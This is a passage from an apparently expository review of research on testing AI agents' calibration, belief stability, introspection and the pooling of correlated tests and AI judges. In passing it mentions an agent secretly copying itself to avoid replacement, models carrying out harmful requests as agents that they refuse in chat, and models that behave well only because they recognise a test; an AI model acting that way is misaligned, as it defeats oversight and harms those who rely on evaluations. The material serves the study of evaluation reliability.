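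The improvement in calibration also looks less impressive in the detailed results. On the airline tasks, all agents were still severely overconfident. Only the newer Claude models had improved, and only modestly. Discrimination had also improved on those tasks, but for most models, keeping only the highest-confidence answers still worked no better than keeping answers at random. On GAIA, most models' confidence was somewhat informative, but newer models were no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures, and some were worse.

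One might object that an agent may cope better with unexpected obstacles if it explores several routes to a goal, and that a brainstorming tool isn't much use if it always produces the same ideas. Rabanser and colleagues reply that the right amount of consistency depends on the application. Someone who has to audit an agent may want it to follow the same steps every time, while others can leave the measures of routes out of the total.

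That is a reasonable reply, but it makes the overall score depend on what the tester chooses to include, so the separate measures are more informative. The objection also doesn't excuse inconsistent outcomes, since no airline wants its agent to approve a refund in three runs and refuse the same request in two. Varied routes may even be better evidence about internal states than fixed ones. A simple script can repeat the same steps, but an agent that keeps reaching the same result despite different obstacles is more likely to have something like a stable goal.

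### Predicting whether a whole task will succeed

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran three models as coding agents on 100 software tasks. They then asked a separate copy of the same model how likely the work was to succeed. This second copy could read the files but couldn't run the code. It gave an estimate before the work began and another after seeing the finished code. In a further version, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the finished code before giving its estimate. These are the average estimates:

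| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the finished code didn't help the models tell successes from failures. The AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the work and between 0.51 and 0.58 after it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The drop is small and could be due to chance, but it occurred in all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes the reviewer more confident. In one task, the model's estimate of success rose from 45% to 82% after it saw the code, which didn't work.

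Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The fall was not a useful warning of failure, because it was larger on tasks that Claude went on to solve (46 percentage points) than on those it failed (38).

Looking for bugs made all three models less overconfident, but not always better at telling solved tasks from failed ones. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on solved tasks and 12 on failed ones. Rescaling its ordinary estimates would have improved its calibration far more. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failed tasks, which is what a user would want, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

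A separate copy made the estimates, so they don't show whether the agent doing the work had any doubts. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent itself for its estimates, with its whole conversation in view, and also found severe overconfidence on the airline tasks, so the overconfidence doesn't seem to come only from using a separate reviewer.

### Do answers about a situation predict conduct in it?

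Running agents is expensive, so testers often describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are poor predictors of how an agent will behave. They apply this criticism to many popular safety benchmarks and to the preference survey by Mazeika and colleagues.

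The argument starts from two assumptions that a tester has to make. One is that a model's answers predict its behaviour when it runs in a harness. The other is that its behaviour carries over from one real situation to another. The paper mainly attacks the first assumption, by listing what changes when a model becomes an agent:

- **Inputs:** A questionnaire gives a short description that points out the moral problem. An agent may have to find the problem among emails, files and chat messages.
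- **Outputs:** A questionnaire usually offers a few possible answers. An agent combines many small actions, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interaction:** A questionnaire usually ends after one answer, whereas an agent responds to the effects of its actions.
- **Processing:** A harness adds memory and prompts the model to plan.

For example, a questionnaire might ask a model whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. A real agent might learn of its replacement only from an email about a software update, among unrelated messages about lunch plans and fire safety.

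These differences don't prove that the behaviour will differ. In the paper's most relevant experiments, models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents. In another experiment, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chats but not in agentic tasks.

Other evidence in the paper is weaker. One harness raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%, but this is evidence that a harness can change what a model can do, not what it tends to do. Models also change their answers when a question is slightly reworded, which makes questionnaires less reliable, but the results on reworded instructions show that agents have the same weakness.

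Even the experiments on harmful requests don't test the assumption directly, because a model that refuses a request in a chat isn't predicting what it would do as an agent. A direct test would ask a model what it would do in a situation and then put it in that situation many times. Tagliabue and Dung's virtual rooms came close to this, and some models followed their stated interests there much more consistently than others. Answers may therefore predict conduct for some models and situations, but it is unsafe to assume that they do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question empirically open.

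One suggestion is to check a safety test on models that developers have deliberately trained to behave badly in a known way. If the test catches most of these models in a range of harnesses and situations, it measures at least part of what it is supposed to. The share it catches would also give an estimate of the test's power, which is usually hard to get. But the estimate would apply only to the kinds of bad behaviour that developers know how to create, and not to models that behave well because they recognise the test.

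### Comparing a survey with a conversation

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, compared models' survey answers with their later behaviour, using a method they call latent profiling. They gave each agent a persona, such as a man in his twenties from a Midwestern city, and told some agents to take a particular stance. Each agent first completed a survey alone, rating its view on a topic, such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, from 1 to 5 and answering nine questions about how easily others change its mind. Pairs of agents then discussed the topic, and another language model rated how much they agreed, also from 1 to 5.

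Because each agent took the survey alone, its conversation partner couldn't have influenced its answers. The researchers also paired agents in many combinations of views, openness and stance instructions. This let them compare, for example, pairs that shared a view on a more controversial topic with pairs that shared a view on a less controversial one.

The agents' behaviour matched their survey answers only in broad terms. With Gemma 3 12B, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with the same view to 1.90 for pairs with opposite views. But two agents that both strongly favoured something averaged 4.8, while two that both strongly disliked it averaged only 2.6. Among pairs with opposite views, the least open agents agreed the most. Telling both agents to take a stance made opponents agree slightly more, when it should have made them agree less.

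The researchers tested nine open models with up to 12 billion weights. In five of them, agreement fell as views diverged, and in seven, it rose with openness. Of four more detailed predictions, two failed in every model and the other two each held in only one model.

These failures matter to researchers who want to use agents in place of human participants, because the predictions come from theories of human behaviour. They are weaker evidence of incoherence, since an agent can behave unlike a person without contradicting itself. The model that rated the conversations may also have mistaken shared complaints for disagreement. Because the survey measured the agent's preference by questionnaire, a mismatch may mean either that the agent ignored its preference in the conversation or that it never had a stable one.

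### Changing a reason and watching the action

In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) assigns an agent a state and then changes it, rather than inferring a state from a survey. For example, if an agent's notes say that a customer has withdrawn permission for a payment, the agent should not make the payment. If the tester removes this veto, the agent should pay. If the tester instead changes the customer's favourite colour, the agent's decision should stay the same.

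Jia applied this idea to reasons, memories and vetoes. The model had to choose one of six actions, such as option A, option B, veto or defer. The scoring program fixed the right action in advance and didn't tell the model which one it was. Causal state binding means that the action follows the relevant information and ignores the rest. Several controls rule out other ways of getting the right action:

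| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Remove the relevant information | The rest of the prompt gives the answer away |
| Replace it with information from another case | The layout of the prompt matters, not the content |
| Choose actions at their usual rates, without the information | The agent is just repeating its most common actions |
| Change an irrelevant detail | The agent changes its action whenever anything changes |

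Removing the relevant information cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B from 99.8% to 3.7%. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-Max always chose the right action, even when the prompt contained only the relevant information. But when that information came from another case, GPT-5.4-mini followed it 95.8% of the time and Qwen3-Max 53.3%. A simple check in the harness that rejected information from other cases reduced both figures to 3.3%.

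The relevant information in that experiment included the code of the right action, so a program that looked up the code and copied it would also have scored perfectly. The test shows that the agent's action depends on that information, but not that the model weighs it as a reason. Jia accordingly says that "causal" refers to the changes the experimenter makes, not to a mechanism inside the model.

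In a more realistic experiment, six models had to find the files responsible for 300 reported software problems without being given the answer. Jia tried to predict when a model would name a correct file among its top three guesses without breaking the task's rules. A prediction based on confidence, agreement between repeated answers and several other measures had an AUROC of 0.873. Adding a score for causal state binding improved the prediction, raising the AUROC to 0.935. This main test covered only finding the right file, not fixing the problem.

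## Do outside tests agree with what is found inside a model?

Jia changed the information in an agent's prompt and checked whether its actions changed to match. Researchers with full access can also remove or alter a part of the agent whose function they know, then repeat a behavioural test. If the test measures what it is meant to, the result should change when they remove or alter the relevant part and stay the same when they do this to an unrelated part.

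This is the strongest check on a behavioural test because it provides systems that definitely lack the property, which testers need to measure the test's power. But nobody knows which part of a large language model to remove to eliminate only its calibration, so the cleanest example comes from much simpler agents.

### Agents without a self-model

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) trained small agents to move around a simulated grid, decide which of two noisy signals they had seen, and state a confidence between 0 and 1. A confidence above 0.5 counted as a bet, which won a point if the answer was right and lost one if it was wrong. Each agent had a self-model, a module that summarised the agent's memory and its intended answer. The confidence came only from this module, while the answer did not pass through it.

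Phua then replaced the self-model's output with zeros in 20 agents trained from different random starting points. Their average accuracy hardly changed, from 88.5% to 88.2%, but the AUROC of their confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.50, which is chance. Phua calls this a loss of calibration, although AUROC measures discrimination. Calibration must also have been poor, because the agents now stated a confidence of about 0.54 for almost everything and were right far more often.

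The result is almost inevitable, since the confidence output reads only the self-model and has no other input. It still shows that the betting test detects this loss and that an accuracy test misses it. In a further experiment, Phua left the self-model intact but switched off the shared memory that it monitors, and the AUROC again fell to about chance (0.49). A tester who saw only this score couldn't tell whether the agent had lost the self-model or the shared memory.

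These agents had a few dozen memory units and a module that Phua had designed for the purpose. Language models have no such labelled part, so the study demonstrates a method but provides little evidence about how these models produce their confidence.

### A secret number that may never have existed

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model can maintain a secret choice. In their version of Twenty Questions, a model received ten numbers, secretly picked one and answered another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation into a side branch and asked there which number the model had picked, so the question did not affect the main game.

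Suppose the model names 35 in the first side branch. In the main game it then says that its number is odd, and in the next side branch it names 47. Both numbers are odd, so the main game contains no contradiction, but the supposed secret has changed. The table shows how often the named number changed from one turn to the next, and how many games contained a contradiction that another language model could find:

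| Model | Turns with a changed number | Games with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 81% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% |

The reply to the side question is an output of the model, although Luo and colleagues describe the question as a way to monitor the model's internal belief. The probabilities of the ten possible replies, which they recorded for some models, are outputs too. The changing replies are good evidence that they don't all come from one stored choice, but they don't show that the model stored 35 and then replaced it with 47. The model may not have picked a number until the side question made it do so, since it can play the game by giving any answer that leaves at least one candidate possible.

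To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to look for the number in the activations from the main game, before anyone asks for it. Luo and colleagues report that the models' choices stayed consistent when the conversation stated the chosen target. This fits the idea that the models had stored no choice in the other games, but the result would look the same if they had stored one and then lost it.

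Whichever explanation is right, outward consistency was a poor guide to whether the model's choice of number was stable. Training Qwen2.5-14B on replies from games without contradictions cut the share of games in which it contradicted itself from 100% to 14%, but its chosen number still changed on 32% of turns, compared with 37% before training. Training it instead to keep the probabilities of the ten candidate numbers close to their initial values cut the changes to 14% of turns, but it still contradicted itself in every game.

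### Information that the answer does not show

Activations can also contain more information than the answers do. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the activations of four open models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, to predict whether an answer was right. The probes worked best on activations at the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

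Because they also tried two methods that don't use activations, their results allow a direct comparison. This table gives the best AUROC of each method for Mistral 7B Instruct:

| Task | Asking the model whether its answer is true | Token probabilities | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Maths | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.92 |

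On the pronoun task, a tester who asked the model about its answers would have concluded that it could not tell which were right, although its activations contained a great deal of information about their correctness.

A probe could get a good score just by detecting hard questions. Orgad and colleagues therefore sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Because all 30 answer the same question, detecting its difficulty doesn't help with the choice. For some kinds of error, such as when the model usually gave a wrong answer but occasionally the right one, the probe's choices were sometimes 30 to 40 percentage points more accurate.

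It is tempting to say that the model believed the right answer and gave another. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set out four conditions for treating a pattern of activations as a belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024):

- **Accuracy:** the pattern tracks the truth on matters where we'd expect the model to be well informed.
- **Coherence:** the patterns for related statements fit together, for example those for a statement and its negation.
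- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the pattern works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the pattern when it produces its output.

Each condition is a matter of degree. Orgad and colleagues' probes do well on accuracy but badly on uniformity. A probe trained on one task rarely predicted errors on another better than token probabilities did, except when the tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. The experiments described here didn't test coherence. In an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on true and false statements could fail on simple negations.

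Use is the hardest condition to reconcile with the idea of a hidden belief. The more often a probe finds the right answer where the model gives a wrong one, the less that information seems to guide what the model writes. Testing for use requires an intervention on the activations, like Tsui's, so a probe alone is also a partial test, even though it reads the model's activations.

It may also be unclear what a probe is detecting. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports experiments that blocked the flow of information from the question's key words in 12 models. For one group of answers, the signal the probe used came from the answer itself. A probe that relies on such a signal may partly be measuring how plausible an answer looks rather than what the model takes to be true.

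The outside evidence has a corresponding gap. The single number that Smolin and Wilder inferred from a model's answers and decisions does well on coherence and uniformity, but they used no measurements from inside the model.

### Can a model predict itself?

Asking a model about itself would be much easier than training probes. A self-report is a behavioural test like any other, and researchers can check it against a fact about the model established separately.

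Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a model had to say what the second letter of its answer to some prompt would be, without writing out the answer or any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the prompt in a separate session and checked. At first the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common result, so the researchers trained each one on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. These are the results on new tasks:

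| Model to be predicted | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% right | 31.8% right (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% right | 36.6% right (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other could, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable in general.

Binder and colleagues then altered a model's behaviour to see whether its self-reports would change too. They trained GPT-4o further on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but gave it no new examples of questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often (35.4% of the time) than the old (21.7%), so its self-reports did shift with its behaviour, though most were still wrong.

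One possible explanation is that the model computes the start of its answer internally and then works out the second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. It would also mean the model predicts itself by doing part of the task, not by using a description of itself.

The advantage disappeared on a question that matters more to users, whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o.

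GPT-4o and Llama also differ in many ways, so each is a weak standard of comparison for the other. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the two sentences in pairs such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". Separately, they asked the model which sentence was better English.

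If a model could access its own probabilities, its replies should match them better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. Even within a single model, the correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, although both usually favoured the grammatical sentence. The result was the same when models had to choose the next word of a text, including random strings of words with no correct next word.

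The two studies are compatible because Song and colleagues gave their models no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues found little ability to self-predict before such training. But Binder and colleagues didn't compare any model with a very similar one, so their results don't show whether a model has information about itself that a very similar model would lack.

A self-report can also be right because the answer can be inferred from the question. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B saw sentences with labels calculated from its own activations and learned to predict the labels of new sentences. A simple classifier given only the words, before the model had processed them, did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell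 almost to the level it would reach by always giving the most common label.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

To rule out such clues, researchers can change a model's activations without changing its input. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The difference is a list of numbers that represents bread. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into it, added these numbers to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

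A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The order was required because a model that mentioned the concept first could have inferred the injection from its own words. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

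Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. A "yes" from this model therefore multiplies the odds of a concept injection by at least 0.2 / 0.03, or about 6.7. A "no" lowers the odds by perhaps only a fifth, because most trials with an injection also produce a "no".

An injection might simply make the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" replies. The model usually failed to detect weak injections, and very strong ones made it talk about the concept or produce garbled text. In one failure, the injected concept was the ocean, and the model reported detecting nothing but added that "the ocean remains calm".

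In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Some models may therefore be able to tell planted text from their own, which matters for tests like Tsui's that plant errors in a model's answer and treat them as the model's own.

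### What did the model notice?

Several groups repeated the injection test on open models in 2026. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced what happens inside Gemma 3 27B during the test. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested six models that can also process images:

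| Study | Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | up to 54% | up to 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | up to 32% | up to 13% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, shown a grey image | 45% | 35% | 3 of 972 |

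The rates aren't directly comparable. Lederman and Mahowald left out garbled replies and reported the rate for the best layer, and the two Gemma experiments used different prompts and strengths.

The large gap between reporting and naming in the first two rows suggests that these models often detected something unusual without being able to identify it. When Qwen named a wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection doesn't depend on the content of the injection, and that models name the right concept only because the injection also makes them more likely to mention it.

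This seems too strong for Gemma. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected the same concepts but asked only for the first word that came to mind, Gemma named the concept in 3% of trials, compared with 31% when they asked about injected thoughts (both figures count only exact matches). Four of the other five models showed no such advantage. The fifth, LLaVA-1.5-7B, couldn't be compared because it didn't follow the first-word instructions.

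Gemma's reports also depended on the image and the wording of the prompt. When the image showed an unrelated object, the share of trials in which Gemma detected and named the injected concept fell from 35% to 3%. Stronger injections often made it report the concept as something it saw in the image. With different prompt wording, it reported injected thoughts for 93% of pictures when nobody had injected anything, naming associations such as "loyalty" for a picture of a dog. A false-alarm rate measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate with another.

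A model that reliably detects injections might only be reacting to anything odd. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had few false alarms on ordinary prompts, but they often reported injections in these text-only trials. Even when the models could answer that someone had manipulated the text, they failed to distinguish this from an injection. Lederman and Mahowald found that, in one of the settings where Qwen detected injections best, an injection also led it to say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

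Singh and colleagues argue that even a perfect score at detecting injections wouldn't show that a model genuinely monitors itself. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some activation is unusually large could detect injections very well. Its output would depend directly on the internal state, but most people wouldn't say it knows anything about itself. Telling the two apart takes evidence about how the model produces its report.

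*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides some of that evidence. In Gemma, one group of internal features responds to many different injections and suppresses another group that otherwise produces the answer "no". Naming the injected concept depends largely on separate processes in later layers. The first group therefore seems to indicate that something was injected more than which concept it was, which supports the first half of Lederman and Mahowald's view.

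The same work shows that behavioural tests can badly underestimate what is inside a model. Developers often train models to refuse certain requests, and this may also teach them to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction linked to refusal from Gemma's activations raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald likewise found that when their models answered "no" after an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in trials without an injection, before later layers reversed this. *Latent Introspection* (2026) looks for similar signals in Qwen-32B's token probabilities, which a tester with grey-box access could also examine.

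Whether a model's reports are informative can also depend on its training. Before its developers trained it to be an assistant, Gemma reported injections in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one, so its reports were no help in detecting them. In another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the reports became informative only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The same question can therefore be a useful test for one version of a model but not another, and a tester who sees only the replies cannot directly tell which version they are testing.

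## How much confidence can several partial tests add up to?

No single test here settles much, so testers usually pool several results. In the earlier consistency check, 90% of coherent systems and 50% of incoherent ones pass, so a single pass raised the probability of coherence from 20% to only 31%. How far five passes would raise it depends on how the tests are related and on what else could explain the passes.

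### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Let H be the hypothesis that a system is coherent. The probability that such a system passes two tests is

P(both passes | H) = P(pass 1 | H) × P(pass 2 | pass 1, H)

The same formula holds for incoherent systems. The results are independent given the hypothesis if, once we know whether the system is coherent, the first result tells us nothing more about the second. The last factor is then simply P(pass 2 | H). Dividing the formula for coherent systems by the one for incoherent systems gives the rule for pooling:

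posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2 × …

A prior probability of 20% that a system is coherent means odds of 0.25. Five independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, raise the odds to 0.25 × 1.8⁵ = 4.72, a probability of about 83%. If the five tests always agree, the last four repeat the first result whether or not the system is coherent. Their likelihood ratios are therefore 1, and the probability stays at 31%, where it was after the first pass.

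Independence is easy to lose even if the tests don't influence one another, because some incoherent systems pass more often than others. Suppose half of them pass any given check 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. The average pass rate is still 50%, but a system that has passed the first check probably belongs to the half that usually passes, so it will pass the second 82% of the time. Incoherent systems then pass all five checks 29.5% of the time and coherent ones 59%. Together, the five passes have a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 18.9 and raise the probability of coherence to only 33%. The linearity test avoids this problem because its guarantee covers every function that is far from linear, not just the average one.

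One failure can outweigh several passes. If a system passes five independent tests and then fails a sixth of the same kind, the failure divides the odds that it is coherent by 5 and lowers the probability from 83% to 49%. If the sixth test is worded more clearly, so that coherent systems fail it only 1% of the time, the failure divides the odds by 50 and lowers the probability to 9%.

### A system that passes every test

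Besides the two hypotheses considered so far, there is a third: a system may lack the property and still pass the tests. Paleka and colleagues' forecaster came close to this, since it became more consistent on the relations they had used to correct it but not reliably on others. Testing it only on the relations used for correction would have overstated its consistency.

Suppose a tester starts with a 20% probability that the system is coherent, 5% that it is an imitator and 75% that it is incoherent in the ordinary way. The imitator passes each test in the battery as often as a coherent system does, 90% of the time, and an ordinary incoherent system passes 50% of the time. Assuming that the results are independent for each kind of system, the probabilities change as follows:

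| Passes in a row | Coherent | Imitator | Ordinary incoherent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| 5 | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| 10 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| 20 | 80% | 20% | under 0.1% |

The passes eliminate the ordinary incoherent system but leave coherence four times as probable as imitation, as it was at the start. More passes therefore can't raise the probability of coherence above 20 / (20 + 5) = 80%. To reach 95% with passes alone, the tester would have to start by giving imitation a probability of at most about 1%, which the battery can't justify.

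If the imitator never fails, while coherent systems fail 10% of the time by accident, a long perfect record eventually becomes evidence against coherence. The probability that the system is coherent peaks at about 63% after six passes and falls to 33% after twenty.

It helps to use a test on which coherent systems and imitators perform differently, such as a kind of consistency check that the developer couldn't have tuned the system for. Suppose coherent systems pass it 90% of the time and all others 10% of the time. After the ten passes in the table, passing this test raises the probability of coherence from 79% to 97%, and failing it lowers the probability to 30%. Designing such a test requires some idea of how an imitator would work.

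### Separately written programs that fail together

An obvious way to get independent tests is to have different people or AI models write and score them. Software engineers once hoped to make critical systems safer in a similar way, by running several separately written programs and taking the majority answer. The expected gain depended on the programs failing independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with one another. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 random acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly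 tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

The shared faults that the researchers analysed all involved programs from both universities, so different backgrounds didn't prevent them. More than one student forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the angle is 180 degrees if measured at the middle point and zero if measured at an end point. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Testers who write consistency checks may likewise all overlook the same kind of inconsistency.

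Knight and Leveson note that their result covers one small program and may not extend to others. It shows that the gain from using several programs may be smaller than if they failed independently, not that there is no gain. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

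### Judges with the same blind spots

Language models now score many behavioural tests, and testers often treat agreement between two models as a sign that a score is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. A model used as a judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them.

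How often two judges accept the same false claim depends on their error rates p₁ and p₂ and on the correlation ρ between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims will be accepted by both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 3.25%.

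Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found that pairing models from different families helped surprisingly little. With one type of activation probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, mixed pairs shared errors slightly more often. Differences in accuracy mattered more than differences in family.

Contradictions can reveal shared errors without an answer key. If two judges both accept that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72, they share an error, whichever statement is true. But if both accept only the false statement, they don't contradict themselves, so this test can't distinguish them from two judges who are right. In one example, two judges share 10 errors on 100 such pairs, and contradictions reveal only 6 of them.

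Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

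With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. An unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as its best member (71.8%). Independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

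These figures may overstate how often the judges were mistaken. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. A third of the items were those on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

The problem also affects forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

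The same formula gives a rough estimate of how dependence would affect the five consistency checks. If their results had an average correlation of 0.391 within both the coherent and incoherent groups of systems, the five checks would provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Passing all five would then raise the probability of coherence to about 44% instead of 83%. This is only an approximation, because average correlation doesn't determine how often systems pass all five.

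### Doubts that more evidence can't remove

Engineers who have to show that a nuclear reactor's safety software is reliable often present two separate arguments. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, asked how much confidence the second argument adds.

In their example, the first argument rests on testing. If the software responds correctly to 4,603 realistic demands in a row, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. The calculation assumes that the tests represent the demands the software will face in operation. Suppose the engineers are only 99% sure of this, and cautiously treat the claim as false if the assumption is. Their doubt is then at most

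0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 ≈ 0.02

So a 1% doubt about the assumption doubles their total doubt. More tests of the same kind can shrink the first term almost to zero, but the doubt about the assumption will remain. Someone testing an agent faces the same limit. If they are only 90% sure that the test inputs resemble later ones, the same cautious reasoning implies that more tests like these can't make them more than 90% sure that the agent will behave well later.

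A second argument can help because it rests on a different assumption. For example, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification depends on the specification capturing what the engineers want. If the two arguments were independent and each gave 90% confidence, together they would give 99%. Bloomfield and Littlewood think such independence is unlikely in practice. In their example, a single failure in testing would also refute the claim that the software has no faults. But they point out that dependence isn't always harmful, because engineers who know the weaknesses of one argument can design the second to avoid them. In a battery of tests, it is therefore better to include a test that would work even if the others were misleading than to add another similar one.

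### Do the tests measure the same thing?

Before pooling results, a tester needs reason to believe that the tests measure the same property. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking this by measuring several properties with several methods. Tests of the same property should agree even when their methods differ (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other properties (discriminant validity).

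Suppose a tester measures coherence and self-correction in many models, each with a quiz and with an agent task. These invented correlations show what the tester might find:

| Pair of tests | If the tests measure the two properties | If they mostly measure the format | If they mostly measure general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence in the quiz and in the agent task | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Coherence and self-correction, both in the quiz | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
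| Coherence in the quiz, self-correction in the agent task | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

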